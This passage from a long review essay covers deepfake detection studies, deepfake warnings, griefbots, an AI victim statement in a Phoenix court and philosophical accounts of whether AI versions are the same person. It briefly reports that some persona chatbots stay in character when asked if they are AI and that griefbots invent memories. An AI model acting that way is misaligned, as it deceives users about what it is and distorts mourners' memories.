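All these viewers watched recordings. A live call should be harder to fake, because the software must keep up with the conversation and the viewer can ask questions. But asking a question did not help the elderly woman in Shandong, who had no reason to be suspicious.

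### Generators, training and comparison

Detection rates depend heavily on the generator and on how the researchers prepared the material. The table shows unaided people's d′ and their accuracy on an even mix of real and AI-generated items.

| What people judged | Generator | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices, edited (Lavan and colleagues) | ElevenLabs, October 2024 | 52% | 0.10 |
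| The same voices (Ivory and colleagues) | ElevenLabs, October 2024 | 54% | 0.20 |
| Cloned voices, unedited (Barrington and colleagues) | ElevenLabs, before March 2025 | 64% | 0.73 |
| Synthetic speech (Choong) | 138 systems, published 2026 | 68% | 0.92 |
| Invented faces (Sulimani and colleagues) | Generated Photos, published 2026 | 65% | 0.76 |
| Invented faces (Ivory and colleagues) | Adobe Firefly, published 2026 | 65% | 0.85 |
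| Invented faces (Kramer and colleagues) | ChatGPT with DALL·E, published 2025 | 43% | −0.50 |
| Celebrities' faces (Kramer and colleagues) | ChatGPT with DALL·E, published 2025 | 52% | 0.10 |

The d′ values for Barrington, Choong and Sulimani are calculated from their average percentages. The value for Kramer's invented faces is negative because participants judged the AI faces to be real more often than the real ones, an effect called hyperrealism. Kramer's team adjusted the colour and blur of each AI image to match a real photograph, so viewers could not rely on picture quality to tell them apart. Most of the generators tested are at least a year or two old, and fakes from current ones are probably harder to detect.

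Training has helped a little. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites an experiment in which untrained people classified 48.2% of faces correctly, while people who had studied typical flaws in AI images classified 59% correctly. Ivory and colleagues describe other training that made people more sceptical but not more accurate. Feedback has only marginally improved people's accuracy with voices.

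Teaching people what to look or listen for is hard because the clues are unreliable. Ivory's participants did better with faces if they reported paying attention to smooth skin, and slightly better with voices if they listened for breathing, even though Lavan's team had edited the breaths out of those recordings. In Barrington's experiment, however, the least accurate listeners relied on breathing more than the most accurate ones did. Kramer and colleagues report that "super-recognisers", people with exceptional memories for faces, may be better than others at detecting AI-generated faces, but showed no advantage with deepfake videos.

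Comparing an image with real photographs may help more. In a third experiment, Kramer and colleagues placed each image to be judged between two photographs of the same celebrity, labelled as real. Participants recognised 56% of the AI images, up from 32% without the labelled photographs, but they also accepted fewer of the real images (62%, down from 70%). Overall accuracy rose to 58%, and participants who knew the face best were again about eight percentage points more accurate than those who knew it least.

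The labels seem to have mattered. In the last experiment, participants saw three unlabelled photographs and had to say which one, if any, was AI-generated. They were right 41% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. But half of the sets contained no AI image, so answering "all real" every time would have scored 50%.

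## Do people keep the two apart when they know which is the AI?

Judges in detection experiments have to work out which words, voice or face came from the AI, but many users of AI versions already know because they built the system or someone told them. Knowing doesn't always prevent carry-over between the AI and the person, as Sarah Baldeo found with her own chatbot.

The best-controlled evidence on the effects of disclosure comes from experiments with fake videos of invented people. Evidence about real relationships comes mostly from interviews with mourners, which have no comparison group.

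### Warnings on a fake confession

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a warning stops a fake video from affecting what viewers think of the person in it. They introduced American participants to John Carter, a fictional local official, and showed them a one-minute video in which he admits to taking a bribe, apparently filmed in secret in a bar. An actor played Carter in the real video. For the deepfake, the researchers swapped in another actor's face. In the control version, the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

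Before watching, some participants read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video", while others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. Afterwards, participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely guilty) and explained their answers. The table shows the second experiment, which had 275 participants.

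| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, words drowned out | None | −0.29 | 10% |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86% |
| Deepfake | Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 63% |
| Deepfake | This is a deepfake | 0.62 | 47% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 90% |
| Real | Deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 82% |
| Real | This is a deepfake | 1.29 | 66% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control (2.14 + 0.29). With the specific warning, it still raised the rating by 0.91 points (0.62 + 0.29), so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky report the remaining effect as a Cohen's d of 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 1.05. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, and is a different quantity from d′. In their first experiment, where 175 people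 saw either the control or the deepfake with the specific warning, Cohen's d was larger, at 0.96.

The third experiment, with 223 British participants, used a different kind of video, in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. People who saw the deepfake with a warning gave an average rating of 1.04, against 2.00 for those who saw the real video without one (d = 0.53). The experiment had no control video, so it is harder to say how much influence remained.

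Some participants may not have believed the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who said the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake said so. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all 75, and 54% of them still relied on the confession to find Carter guilty, compared with 12% in the control group. In the second experiment, the gap between people who believed the warning and the control group was smaller (d = 0.44), and its interval barely excluded zero. The researchers appear to have counted "maybe" as believing the warning, so some of these people may have suspected the video was fake without being sure.

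Carter is fictional, which is a more serious problem. Nothing outside the story could make him guilty or innocent, and participants might reasonably guess that a story about a bribe includes a corrupt official. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Carter. Anna's friends know a great deal about her, so a labelled fake of her confessing to a crime would probably affect them less.

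The warning also left open whether Carter had taken the bribe, since "This video is fake" means only that he did not say those words on camera. A fuller correction may work better. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), deepfakes of invented political scandals gave some of the 443 participants false memories of the scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, though they were not consistently more effective than plain text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. In debriefings of this kind, researchers normally tell participants that the event never happened, as well as that the video was fake.

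Petrova (2026), however, in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Giving people a second reason for doubt doesn't seem to help either. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a deepfake witness accused someone of a crime, and warning people about the deepfake worked no better when the researchers also undermined the witness's credibility.

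Labels change some judgements. For example, people rate an answer as less helpful when they believe AI wrote it. But Clark and Lewandowsky cite another study in which disclosure made no significant difference to whether people followed a language model's moral advice. Baldeo's son might likewise think less of the chatbot's prose than of his mother's and still follow its advice.

### Mourners who know, and talk to it anyway

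The people in these videos said only what a scriptwriter had chosen, and viewers could not reply. But griefbot users talk with the bots, often for months.

For *The "Conversation" about Loss*, Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners, nine of them men, who had used chatbots while grieving. Some had simulated the person who died, while others wanted a companion. The mourners stressed repeatedly that they knew the chatbot was not the dead person. One man, who had never been able to say goodbye to a close friend, said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". Another said he had known all along that his chatbot was a simulation of his father, but he was still moved when it asked whether it could pray for him, because his father would have asked that too.

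*Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects similar remarks from users who have spoken publicly. Joshua Barbeau, who made a chatbot of his late fiancée, said, "Intellectually, I know it's not really Jessica", and added that emotions are not intellectual. Christi Angel knew she was using an AI system, but once she began chatting, she felt she was talking to her dead partner.

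Longer use produces the same mixture. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to such a chatbot for at least a month, most of them using the general-purpose assistant Doubao. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that talking to the AI grandmother felt like being forgiven, although she knew it was not real. When the chatbot apologised that it could only hug her "in emptiness", she called it grandma and said she was sorry too.

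Another user corrected a reply by writing, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She addresses the chatbot as her father while complaining that it doesn't talk as he did. She clearly knows the difference between them, but she isn't treating the chatbot as a mere program.

People's experiences are probably less clear-cut than these interviews suggest. Few people would tell a researcher that they believe their father lives in a computer, and Xygkou and colleagues suspect that some participants played down their attachment for fear of being judged. Both teams also recruited people who were already using chatbots, so they likely missed mourners who tried one and found it useless or disturbing.

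### Speaking as the person, or about them

Designers can try to keep the AI and the person apart by choosing how the system refers to the person. Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, call a system that speaks as the dead person a "reincarnation" and one that presents itself as standing for them a "representation". It matters whether the system says "I", whether it uses the past tense for the person's life, and whether it may claim to be alive. Its name can also help. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a chatbot of his late father, Fred, and the family calls it Fredbot. Baldeo's chatbot, which referred to her as "your mom", was a representation of a living person.

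Morris and Brubaker expected reincarnations to make mourners more likely to become convinced that the system truly is the person. Some persona bots add to that risk by staying in character when asked whether they are AI, as Shi and colleagues' did. The chat can then contradict a notice that the user read a few minutes earlier.

Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, tried both designs with 16 bereaved people. Each participant described someone who had died, then chatted for about 20 minutes each with a system that spoke as that person and one that spoke about them, in random order. A researcher copied the messages into ChatGPT, lightly edited the replies and pasted them back, which took 60 to 90 seconds each time. The team had introduced this researcher at the start and emphasised that it was all a simulation.

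Participants mostly preferred the system that spoke as the person, and found it more immediate and believable. But in several sessions, people began calling the third-person narrator "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it introduced itself. One man wrote to it, "Grandpa, I don't know if I'm on the right path". When it described what his grandfather would have said, he replied, "That sounds like him," now referring to his grandfather in the third person. Nobody treated the first-person system as a narrator.

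The third-person design gave some people the distance it was meant to. A woman who had lost her mother preferred it because it "felt less like impersonating". But the man who wrote to his grandfather disliked having a stranger introduce itself as his grandfather's representative. Another participant found the narrator more like her grandmother than the first-person version was, because her grandmother used to talk at people in long monologues. The designers had not foreseen this.

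Manning and colleagues do not report how many participants ignored the third-person framing, so the experiment shows that people do this but not how often. Each participant also had only one session, and a chat window encourages people to address whoever seems to be on the other end. A better test would assign mourners to one design or the other for several months, then compare what the two groups remember and believe about the person who died.

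A wrong word reminded people that they were talking to a machine more often than the narrator's grammar did. One man's simulated stepfather greeted him in a way that the real one never would have. He could not get back into the conversation, and recalled thinking, "that's not him anymore". Li and Lan's users had similar moments when a chatbot misremembered something. If such mistakes are what remind users, making an AI version more like the real person will remove some of the reminders they now rely on.

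### Make-believe, habit, bond or belief

To explain why someone would say "grandma" to a program they know is a program, Hatherley and colleagues start from the idea of make-believe, which they take from the philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler. The user imagines that the dead person is present, much as a theatre audience can weep for a character without believing that anyone has died. Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story compare the exchange to theatre in which the audience joins in, with the chatbot as an actor improvising from notes about the role.

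Habit is a simpler explanation. People say "you" to whatever answers them, and someone who called her grandmother "grandma" for 30 years has no other word ready. One of Manning's participants said, "I don't see this chatbot as a person, but I still say 'you.'" Philosophers call an automatic response that persists despite what a person believes an "alief", such as the fear people feel when standing on a glass floor they know will hold.

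Grief researchers also speak of continuing bonds, the inner relationships that mourners keep with the dead. Many of these researchers regard such bonds as a normal part of mourning. On this account, the mourner is using the chatbot to talk to the dead person. A Character.AI user quoted in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) compared it to talking at a grave and imagining the reply. One of Xygkou's participants said he used his chatbot to refresh his memory of his fiancée so that he could connect with that memory. The comparison with a grave is imperfect because the chatbot replies and, as Morris and Brubaker point out, the dead usually do not.

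Continuing bonds explain why a mourner wants the conversation, and make-believe or habit explains how she can have it without being fooled, so these accounts can all be true of the same person. The competing account is that she actually believes the AI is the person who died. Rebecca Nolan, who built a "Dadbot", learned while making it that her mother was dying. She was wary of the project, but part of her thought that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that such a person may be in a state between believing and not believing.

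The four explanations predict different behaviour:

- If it is make-believe, the user should be able to drop it at will, and shouldn't act on what the chatbot says about facts that only the dead person knew. A widow might enjoy asking the chatbot where her husband hid the spare key, but she wouldn't take up the floorboards because of its answer.
- If it is habit, people should slip into "you" just as easily with a narrator that describes a stranger's grandmother. Manning and colleagues did not include that comparison.
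- If the bond is with the dead person, the user should also talk to them in other ways, and should be able to replace one chatbot with another that is as good. Morris and Brubaker warn of "second deaths", in which a mourner grieves again because a service has closed. Grief of that kind would suggest that some of the attachment had moved to the system itself.
- If it is belief, the user should expect the chatbot to know things that nobody put into it, and should rely on it when a mistake would be costly.

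To settle this, researchers would have to observe what people do, because all four kinds of user might say "I know it's not really him" in an interview. The answer may also vary between cultures. Morris and Brubaker note that talking to ancestors is already ordinary for many people in East Asia, so there may be no need for a special explanation of why Li and Lan's participants address a dead grandmother.

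### When the copy changes the memory

A chatbot's replies can change how users remember the person it imitates, even if no user believes it is that person. One of Li and Lan's participants showed her AI grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day, and that the participant had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The participant didn't remember this, and afterwards she wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

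She already knew that the chatbot was an AI, so disclosing that could not help her. She needed to know where this story came from. The chatbot might have drawn it from something she had typed in, or invented it to fit the photograph. Fredbot avoids the problem by answering only with exact quotations from what Fred Kurzweil left behind. A system that writes new replies could at least show which records, if any, each reply is based on.

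Users should sometimes take account of what an AI version says. The fake confession was no evidence about Carter, so it should have had no influence. But a chatbot built from a father's letters provides some evidence about him, though weak, and if his daughter learns from it that he once considered emigrating, that may be true. She can go wrong by trusting it too much or too little.

Li and Lan also found that users tended to idealise the dead. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's stubbornness and sternness, because she didn't want him to become like that. Another kept family shame out of the material she gave the chatbot. The models probably add to this, since AI versions tend to be more agreeable and reasonable than the people they imitate. But mourners have always remembered the dead kindly, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the chatbots added. Some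 Character.AI users warn one another that a chatbot may overwrite real memories.

People also carry over what they know about the original person to the AI version. When a chatbot of one man's uncle forgot things, the man reasoned that his uncle had been old and that forgetting was normal. Xygkou and colleagues noticed the same habit of treating a chatbot's mistakes as the dead person's own failings. This reasoning makes a poor copy's mistakes look like evidence that it is faithful.

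The effect could be strongest on people who never knew the real person. One of Xygkou's participants, a software engineer, trained a chatbot on conversations with his late father and lets his daughter, who never met her grandfather, talk to it on special days. Afterwards she asks her father about things the chatbot couldn't answer, and he explains what it meant. She has no memories of her grandfather to check the chatbot against, so only her father can correct it.

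Much less is known about living people, although an AI version that is rude to someone could immediately harm the person it is based on. The closest evidence is again about Carter. In the first experiment, people who saw the deepfake with a warning rated him about one standard deviation less suitable for public office than the control group did (d = 1.02).

Microsoft has tested "Dittos", agents that attend Teams meetings with the face and voice of an absent colleague. In *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025), Leong and colleagues found that Dittos improved participants' sense of presence, trust and decision-making. *IRL Dittos* (2025), which extends the idea to agents in shared physical spaces, lists hesitancy to challenge an AI's decisions as one of the problems with such systems. People may hesitate because they treat the agent as having the colleague's authority, or because they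 defer to software in general. Comparing a Ditto with an agent that gives the same answers but has an unfamiliar face would help to separate these explanations. Nobody seems to have tested whether colleagues think less of the absent person after their Ditto says something foolish.

### A dead man's statement in court

On 1 May 2025, a court in Phoenix, Arizona, sentenced Gabriel Horcasitas for killing Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road-rage shooting. Pelkey's family showed the judge an AI-generated video of him. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses his killer in court* (2025) quotes the likeness as saying that in another life the two men "probably could have been friends", and that he believed in forgiveness. His sister, Stacey Wales, told Newsday that the family had been careful not to make him say anything he wouldn't have said or believed.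 Because the family had decided on the words beforehand, the video was closer to the scripted Carter videos than to a griefbot.

Judge Todd Lang knew he was watching an AI version of Chris Pelkey. "I loved that AI", he told the family. He said they had demanded the maximum sentence but had "allowed Chris to speak from his heart, as you saw it", and that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* also quotes him as saying that the statement felt "genuine", and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecutors had asked for.

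On a charitable reading, everyone in the room understood that the video was fiction, and it did no harm. The words "as you saw it" suggest that Lang took the speech as the family's view of Pelkey, and relatives often tell courts what a victim would have wanted. The video was also one statement among many. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) reports that the judge had nearly 50 written statements and heard ten people speak. Neither the judge nor the defence objected when the video played, and Horcasitas did not obviously benefit from being forgiven.

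But Lang also credited the forgiveness to Pelkey himself. If Wales had said, "I think Chris would have forgiven you", the judge could have weighed it as a sister's opinion. The same opinion sounded like Pelkey's own testimony when the AI version of him said it. Wales told Newsday that the aim was to humanise her brother and "to reach the judge", and it seems to have worked.

Horcasitas's lawyer, Jason Lamm, appealed at once. In ABC15's *Defense attorney appeals after AI video used in court sentencing*, he objects to "reincarnating Chris Pelkey through AI". Morris and Brubaker use the same word for a system that speaks as the dead person. Lamm expected the appeal court to consider whether the judge had improperly relied on the video, according to KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting*.

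We can't tell from the ten-and-a-half-year sentence whether the video influenced the judge. It may have led him to give a shorter sentence, made the loss more vivid and led him to give a longer one, or changed nothing. A mock sentencing could test this. Some judges would hear a sister read the words as her own view of what her brother would say, others would see his AI version say them, and the rest would hear neither. The first two groups would both know that the family had chosen the words, so any difference between the sentences they gave would come from the dead man's face and voice.

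## Is the AI version in any sense the same person?

Judge Lang credited Christopher Pelkey, who was dead, with forgiveness, but gave no sign of believing that Pelkey had come back. Some companies encourage a stronger belief. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) quotes one that promises to ensure a customer's "essence lives on in perpetuity". Whether an AI version could be the person, or carry on some part of them, depends on what "the same person" means.

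### Two white billiard balls

The word "same" covers two relations, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit separated using the example of two white billiard balls. The balls can be qualitatively identical, meaning that they have the same properties, but they are numerically distinct because there are two of them. If someone paints one red, the two are no longer qualitatively identical, but the painted ball is numerically the same ball as before. In an example from Annoni and colleagues, two children with the same bicycle may own two bicycles of one model, but two children with the same mother have one mother between them.

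Any number of things can be alike, to varying degrees, without being the same thing. Numerical identity has no degrees, and a thing has it only to itself, so no amount of likeness can add up to it. Suppose an AI version of Anna passed every test, so that her sister could only guess which was Anna, and its answers matched Anna's as closely as Anna's own would two weeks later. It would still be a second thing, just as two white balls that look exactly alike are two balls. The tests are designed on this basis, since a judge who tries to tell Anna from her AI version is choosing between two candidates.

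Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025), in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, make the same point with the film *Swan Song*. Cameron, who is terminally ill, secretly lets a near-perfect clone with all his memories take his place in the family. The philosophers add to the story that doctors later cure Cameron and he lives out a full life elsewhere, which makes it clear that there are two men. His wife, Poppy, is wrong to think she is still living with her husband, even though she never notices a difference.

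In Campbell and colleagues' other example, someone secretly swaps a mother's newborn daughter for the baby's identical twin. The mother feeds and comforts the second baby as she did the first, but her relationship with the first daughter has not continued with the second. They conclude that nobody can continue a relationship with a dead person by talking to a griefbot unless the griefbot is that person. But they allow that talking to one may support a mourner's continuing bond with the dead.

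### Copies that exist at the same time

While Sarah Baldeo was travelling for work, her chatbot advised her son. If the chatbot had been Baldeo, she would have been two things at once, and her son could have switched one off without the other noticing. Many griefbots raise the same problem, because people often build them before the original dies. Someone might reply that the program becomes the person at death. Campbell and colleagues find this coherent but ad hoc. The program may be the same the day after the death as the day before, so it is hard to see what would have made it that person.

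Having several copies makes the difficulty worse. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, point out that an AI version of a man would differ depending on whether it was trained on his conversations with his grandchild or with his drinking companions. If the family ran both versions and each were numerically identical to the grandfather, they would also be identical to each other, because identity is transitive. But the family could delete one and keep the other, so they are two things, and at most one could be him.

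One response to the problem of duplicates is that a copy counts as the person only while there is no other equally good candidate. Whether a widow's husband survives as the program on her laptop would then depend on whether his brother has started another copy in a different city, which seems strange.

Multiple copies are also likely in practice. *I Contain Multitudes*, by D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, expects people to leave several AI versions with different jobs. One might chat with the family, another might speak to the public, and others might answer historians' questions or carry on unfinished work. A single version that knew everything would be a tempting target for hackers, and relatives may want a warmer manner than a museum does. Some users will want a version that keeps learning, and others one that never changes. The paper ends by asking which of these fragments would be "(most)"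 us. Numerical identity doesn't come in degrees, so the question makes sense only if we care about something that does.

### Three accounts of personal identity

Anna looks and thinks quite differently at 40 than she did at six, but she is still the same person. Philosophers disagree about why, and their main answers give different reasons for denying that an AI version of Anna could be her.

On physical or biological accounts, Anna remains the same person because the same body, brain or living organism continues. This explains why she would still be Anna in a coma, or after losing most of her memories to dementia. A chatbot has no physical continuity with her, so on these accounts it isn't Anna. Campbell and colleagues note that putting the chatbot in a robot that looks like her would make no difference.

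Psychological accounts instead base identity on memories, beliefs, intentions and character. Parfit distinguished connectedness, meaning direct links such as remembering yesterday's quarrel, from continuity, meaning overlapping chains of strong connectedness. At 80, Anna may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being 60, at 60 she remembered being 40, and so on back to six. These accounts explain why many people feel they would go with their mind if someone moved it into a new body. They are also the most promising for AI versions, because they don't obviously require a biological body.

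Campbell and colleagues still think an AI version isn't the same person. Memories and beliefs are about things, whereas a language model converts text into numbers and predicts what comes next from statistical associations. A sentence that reads like a memory is therefore poor evidence that the model remembers anything. This inference is open to dispute, because how a system learned to produce sentences doesn't settle whether it has come to represent what they are about. Annoni and colleagues acknowledge a debate over how far language models have mental states.

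But the psychological account also requires many connections. Parfit counted connectedness as strong only if the number of connections from one day to the next was at least half the number in nearly every actual person's life. An AI version of Anna starts from what she wrote down or told an interviewer. Most of what she will remember tomorrow about today isn't in any record, so even a model with real beliefs would have too few of hers.

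Narrative accounts concern a different sense of identity, the one people mean when they say they no longer know who they are. In this sense, Anna's identity is the story that ties together her past, values and plans. Voinea and colleagues use the related idea of practical identity, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defined as a "description under which you value yourself". Practical identity depends heavily on relationships, so losing her husband can leave a woman unsure who she is.

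An AI version's ability to tell Anna's story fluently in the first person doesn't show that it shares her narrative identity, since a biographer could do the same by writing "I" throughout. Campbell and colleagues argue that narrative identity presupposes numerical identity, because a life story belongs to the person who lived it. They imagine a griefbot that is asked what it has been doing since the last conversation and answers that it has been baking blueberry muffins. The answer adds no episode to the dead woman's life, because nobody baked any muffins.

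### Parfit's doubt that identity matters

Parfit thought that people who ask whether they will survive often care about the wrong relation. In his most famous thought experiment, a machine scans your body, destroys it and sends the data to another machine, which builds an exact copy with all your memories and plans. He judged this "about as good as ordinary survival". If the scanner instead leaves you alive, you and the copy are two people, so the copy can't be you. But the copy is exactly as it would have been if the scanner had destroyed you, and Parfit did not think that your prospects could be so much worse merely because you were still alive.

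He concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness or continuity, whatever its cause. Either relation can hold between one person and several successors, and connectedness comes in degrees. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, illustrates these degrees with the imagined case of Shriya, who dies and is restored from a backup. If the backup is five months old, the loss looks something like amnesia. If it dates from when she was five years old, the new Shriya will be nothing like the one who died, and the loss looks much more like death. A builder who trains a model on Anna's old messages also has to choose which period of her life to copy.

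In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) use Parfit's view to argue that an AI version could continue a person in a limited sense. They first imagine a replica that keeps everything about someone's psychology, perhaps including conscious experience. It would extend the person almost entirely, but nobody can build one. A more realistic "zombie" replica has no experiences, but it uses a great deal of information about the person to say and do what they would. Karpus and Strasser consider an advanced chatbot a good candidate for this second kind.

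Karpus and Strasser think that whether a zombie replica extends the person at all depends on whether psychological connections require consciousness, which they leave open. If they do, the replica doesn't extend the person, but if they don't, it may carry "slivers" of her, a few of the beliefs or dispositions that made Anna who she was, though too few for the replica to be Anna.

A replica might pass on slivers of a person even if it carries none. Suppose Ben talks to Anna's AI version and sincerely adopts one of her convictions. On Karpus and Strasser's view, a little of her psychology continues in him. If he had reacted against her conviction, she would merely have influenced him. A book can do the same for its author. Karpus and Strasser ask whether their conclusions are "bonkers", since parts of Jesus and Muhammad might then live on in their followers. They suggest ways to avoid this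 conclusion, such as requiring consciousness or the ability to form one's own beliefs, but they are also prepared to accept it.

Accepting this view may not commit us to much. If Anna survives in her AI version only as an author survives in her readers, her widower hasn't got her back, and plenty of people already believed that the dead live on in that sense. A sliver also has to come from the person. An author chose the words in her book, but the AI versions that Peng and colleagues tested answered more like a generic chatbot than like the people they imitated. (Park and colleagues' newer versions, built from fuller records, did better.) If the model supplied the conviction that Ben adopted, he hasn't gained a sliver of the person it imitated.

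### Could a copy provide what people want from a longer life?

In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) ask whether a "digital doppelgänger", their term for an AI version of a person, could achieve some of the aims people have in wanting a longer life, without keeping anyone's body alive. They call this extending the "person-span", as opposed to the biological lifespan. They concede that a doppelgänger may not literally extend the person on the dominant accounts of identity. Their main claim is that it could still help with some of these aims, including completing projects, leaving a legacy and maintaining certain aspects of relationships.

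The proposal is most convincing for aims that don't depend on who achieves them. If a botanist wants her catalogue of mosses finished, a program trained on her notes could do it, though a good student might do it just as well. But if she wants to see her granddaughter marry, no program can do that for her. Iglesias and colleagues seem to accept this limit. According to Karpus and Strasser, they argue that most replicas could not extend anyone's subjective experience.

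Many aims fall in between. A father may want his children to keep getting advice after his death, and want the advice to be his. In *The Authenticity Requirement*, a reply to Iglesias and colleagues, Battisti (2025) writes that using digital twins for such purposes "can be self-defeating". His later paper with Annoni and Marchegiani cites this reply for the point that AI versions produce plausible but not authentic outputs.

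The father's plan to preserve his influence could defeat itself. His daughter asks the AI version whether to leave her job. It gives sensible advice in his voice, which he would never have given, and she follows it and feels grateful to him. After ten years of this, the model's influence has largely replaced the influence he hoped to preserve. The objection gets weaker as AI versions become more faithful, and it hardly applies to one like Fredbot, which only repeats what the dead man wrote.

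Other replies in the same journal question whether the person gains anything. *Who Achieves What?* (2025) asks whose achievement it is when a doppelgänger secures one of these goods. The botanist could answer that she doesn't mind, as long as the catalogue exists. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, finds it plausible that a copy could serve some aims, such as those of a writer, but his subtitle, "They Will Matter When Conscious", ties their importance to consciousness. Häyry and Sukenick (2025) go further and argue that no one can create such doppelgängers ethically.

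Iglesias and colleagues ask whether a digital twin might be "an extension of the self or of personal identity". Annoni and colleagues argue that this question confuses the two meanings of "same", because twins are by definition two individuals. Their complaint about the wording is fair, but it does little to weaken the proposal, since a catalogue of mosses can be a botanist's legacy even if someone else finishes it.

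### Three readings of "digital twin"

In engineering, a "digital twin" is a computer model that is continuously updated with data from a physical object. Annoni and colleagues give the example of a car's dashboard display, which updates from the car's sensors. Even a precise three-dimensional model of the car is not a digital twin if it is static. Engineers don't confuse a turbine with its model, but Annoni and colleagues worry that users of a personal "twin" will mistake it for the person or an equivalent.

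They require "strong similarity" but not a perfect likeness, since even identical twins differ. They distinguish three readings of the term, according to what has to be similar.

On the behaviourist reading, only the outputs matter. Anna, or people who know her, must be able to recognise both the style and the content as hers. The AI version needn't predict her exact words, because Anna herself might answer differently after a bad night. Annoni and colleagues propose checking this with a personal Turing test. If people who know Anna can't reliably tell the AI version's messages from hers, it has achieved strong similarity in that setting.

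They argue that current systems fail even this test, for three reasons. A person's records have gaps, so an AI version of Parfit may have to guess where he most liked to take photographs. Language models also sometimes invent answers when the right one is in the records. And people change while a trained model stays the same, so it is unclear which period of Parfit's life it should imitate.

The representational reading also requires the AI version to have the information that shaped the person, and to act as one agent with consistent values at work, at home and among friends. A model trained only on Parfit's philosophy would miss his passion for photography. The information must also play the right part in producing an answer. A model might correctly say that Parfit enjoyed photography, but only by inferring it from what similar people enjoy. If he came to love it on trips to Venice, his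 AI version should base that answer on information about those trips.

According to Annoni and colleagues, no current system comes close to being the same person as the one it imitates. Records capture a tiny part of a life and leave out thoughts that the person never expressed. People may also behave differently when they know someone is recording them. A single model that played all of a person's roles might repeat to her boss what she had told her husband. Builders can avoid this by running separate models for separate roles, but those models would only appear to be a single agent.

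On the phenomenal reading, the AI version must also have experiences like the person's own. A twin of Parfit would have to feel something like what Parfit felt when he discussed philosophy. Annoni and colleagues think language models are almost certainly not conscious, and compare them to actors who play a character without being that character.

Annoni and colleagues therefore want a different name. They suggest "role-playing system", which makes clear that the software is performing, and "linguistic pattern engine", which they think would suit doctors and lawyers, but they don't commit to either. The second term seems too broad, because it describes any language model and omits that this one imitates a particular person.

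Voinea, Porsdam Mann and Earp had already proposed the term "AI SIM", short for AI simulation of an individual mind. They disliked "twin" for nearly the opposite reason, because a twin is a different individual, whereas these systems simulate the original person. Annoni and colleagues think "AI SIM" still promises too much psychological likeness. *From AI SIM to AI twinning* suggests a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication, so the name could change as the technology improves.

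### Do AI versions really fail the behaviourist test?

Annoni and colleagues base their behaviourist verdict largely on the Daniel Dennett experiment, in which they say expert readers could "reliably" tell his answers from the model's. Karpus and Strasser cite the same experiment as evidence that the task was difficult even for experts. Each description is partly right, because the experts did much better than chance but were wrong about half the time. Annoni and colleagues don't say how often judges must be right to count as reliable.

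The model in that experiment was GPT-3. Later systems have come closer, but none has clearly fooled people who know the real person. IMPersona's judges could tell the best AI version from the real person to some extent, and the Personal Imitation Game was too small to show whether friends could. No one seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 this way, so this part of the conclusion could soon be out of date.

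A defender of the word "twin" can also argue that a personal Turing test seems too strict for digital twins. Parents and close friends usually learn to tell identical twins apart, so real twins might fail it.

The three reasons for failure are also open to question. An AI version that doesn't know where Parfit liked to take photographs will get that question wrong, but Annoni and colleagues said it needn't reproduce his exact answers. A builder can update Anna's AI version without retraining the model by adding her new messages to a retrieval system every day. A dead man's opinions no longer change, although his family may disagree about which period of his life the griefbot should represent.

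The *Question Time* study supports the verdict better, because an imitated answer could seem more authentic than the panellist's own and still take a different position. If behaving like Anna includes holding her opinions, an AI version can satisfy her friends and still not behave like her.

Better imitation would provide much less support for the other two readings. A model could fool everyone who met Parfit without having any information about his trips to Venice, let alone having experienced them.

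### A mind of its own

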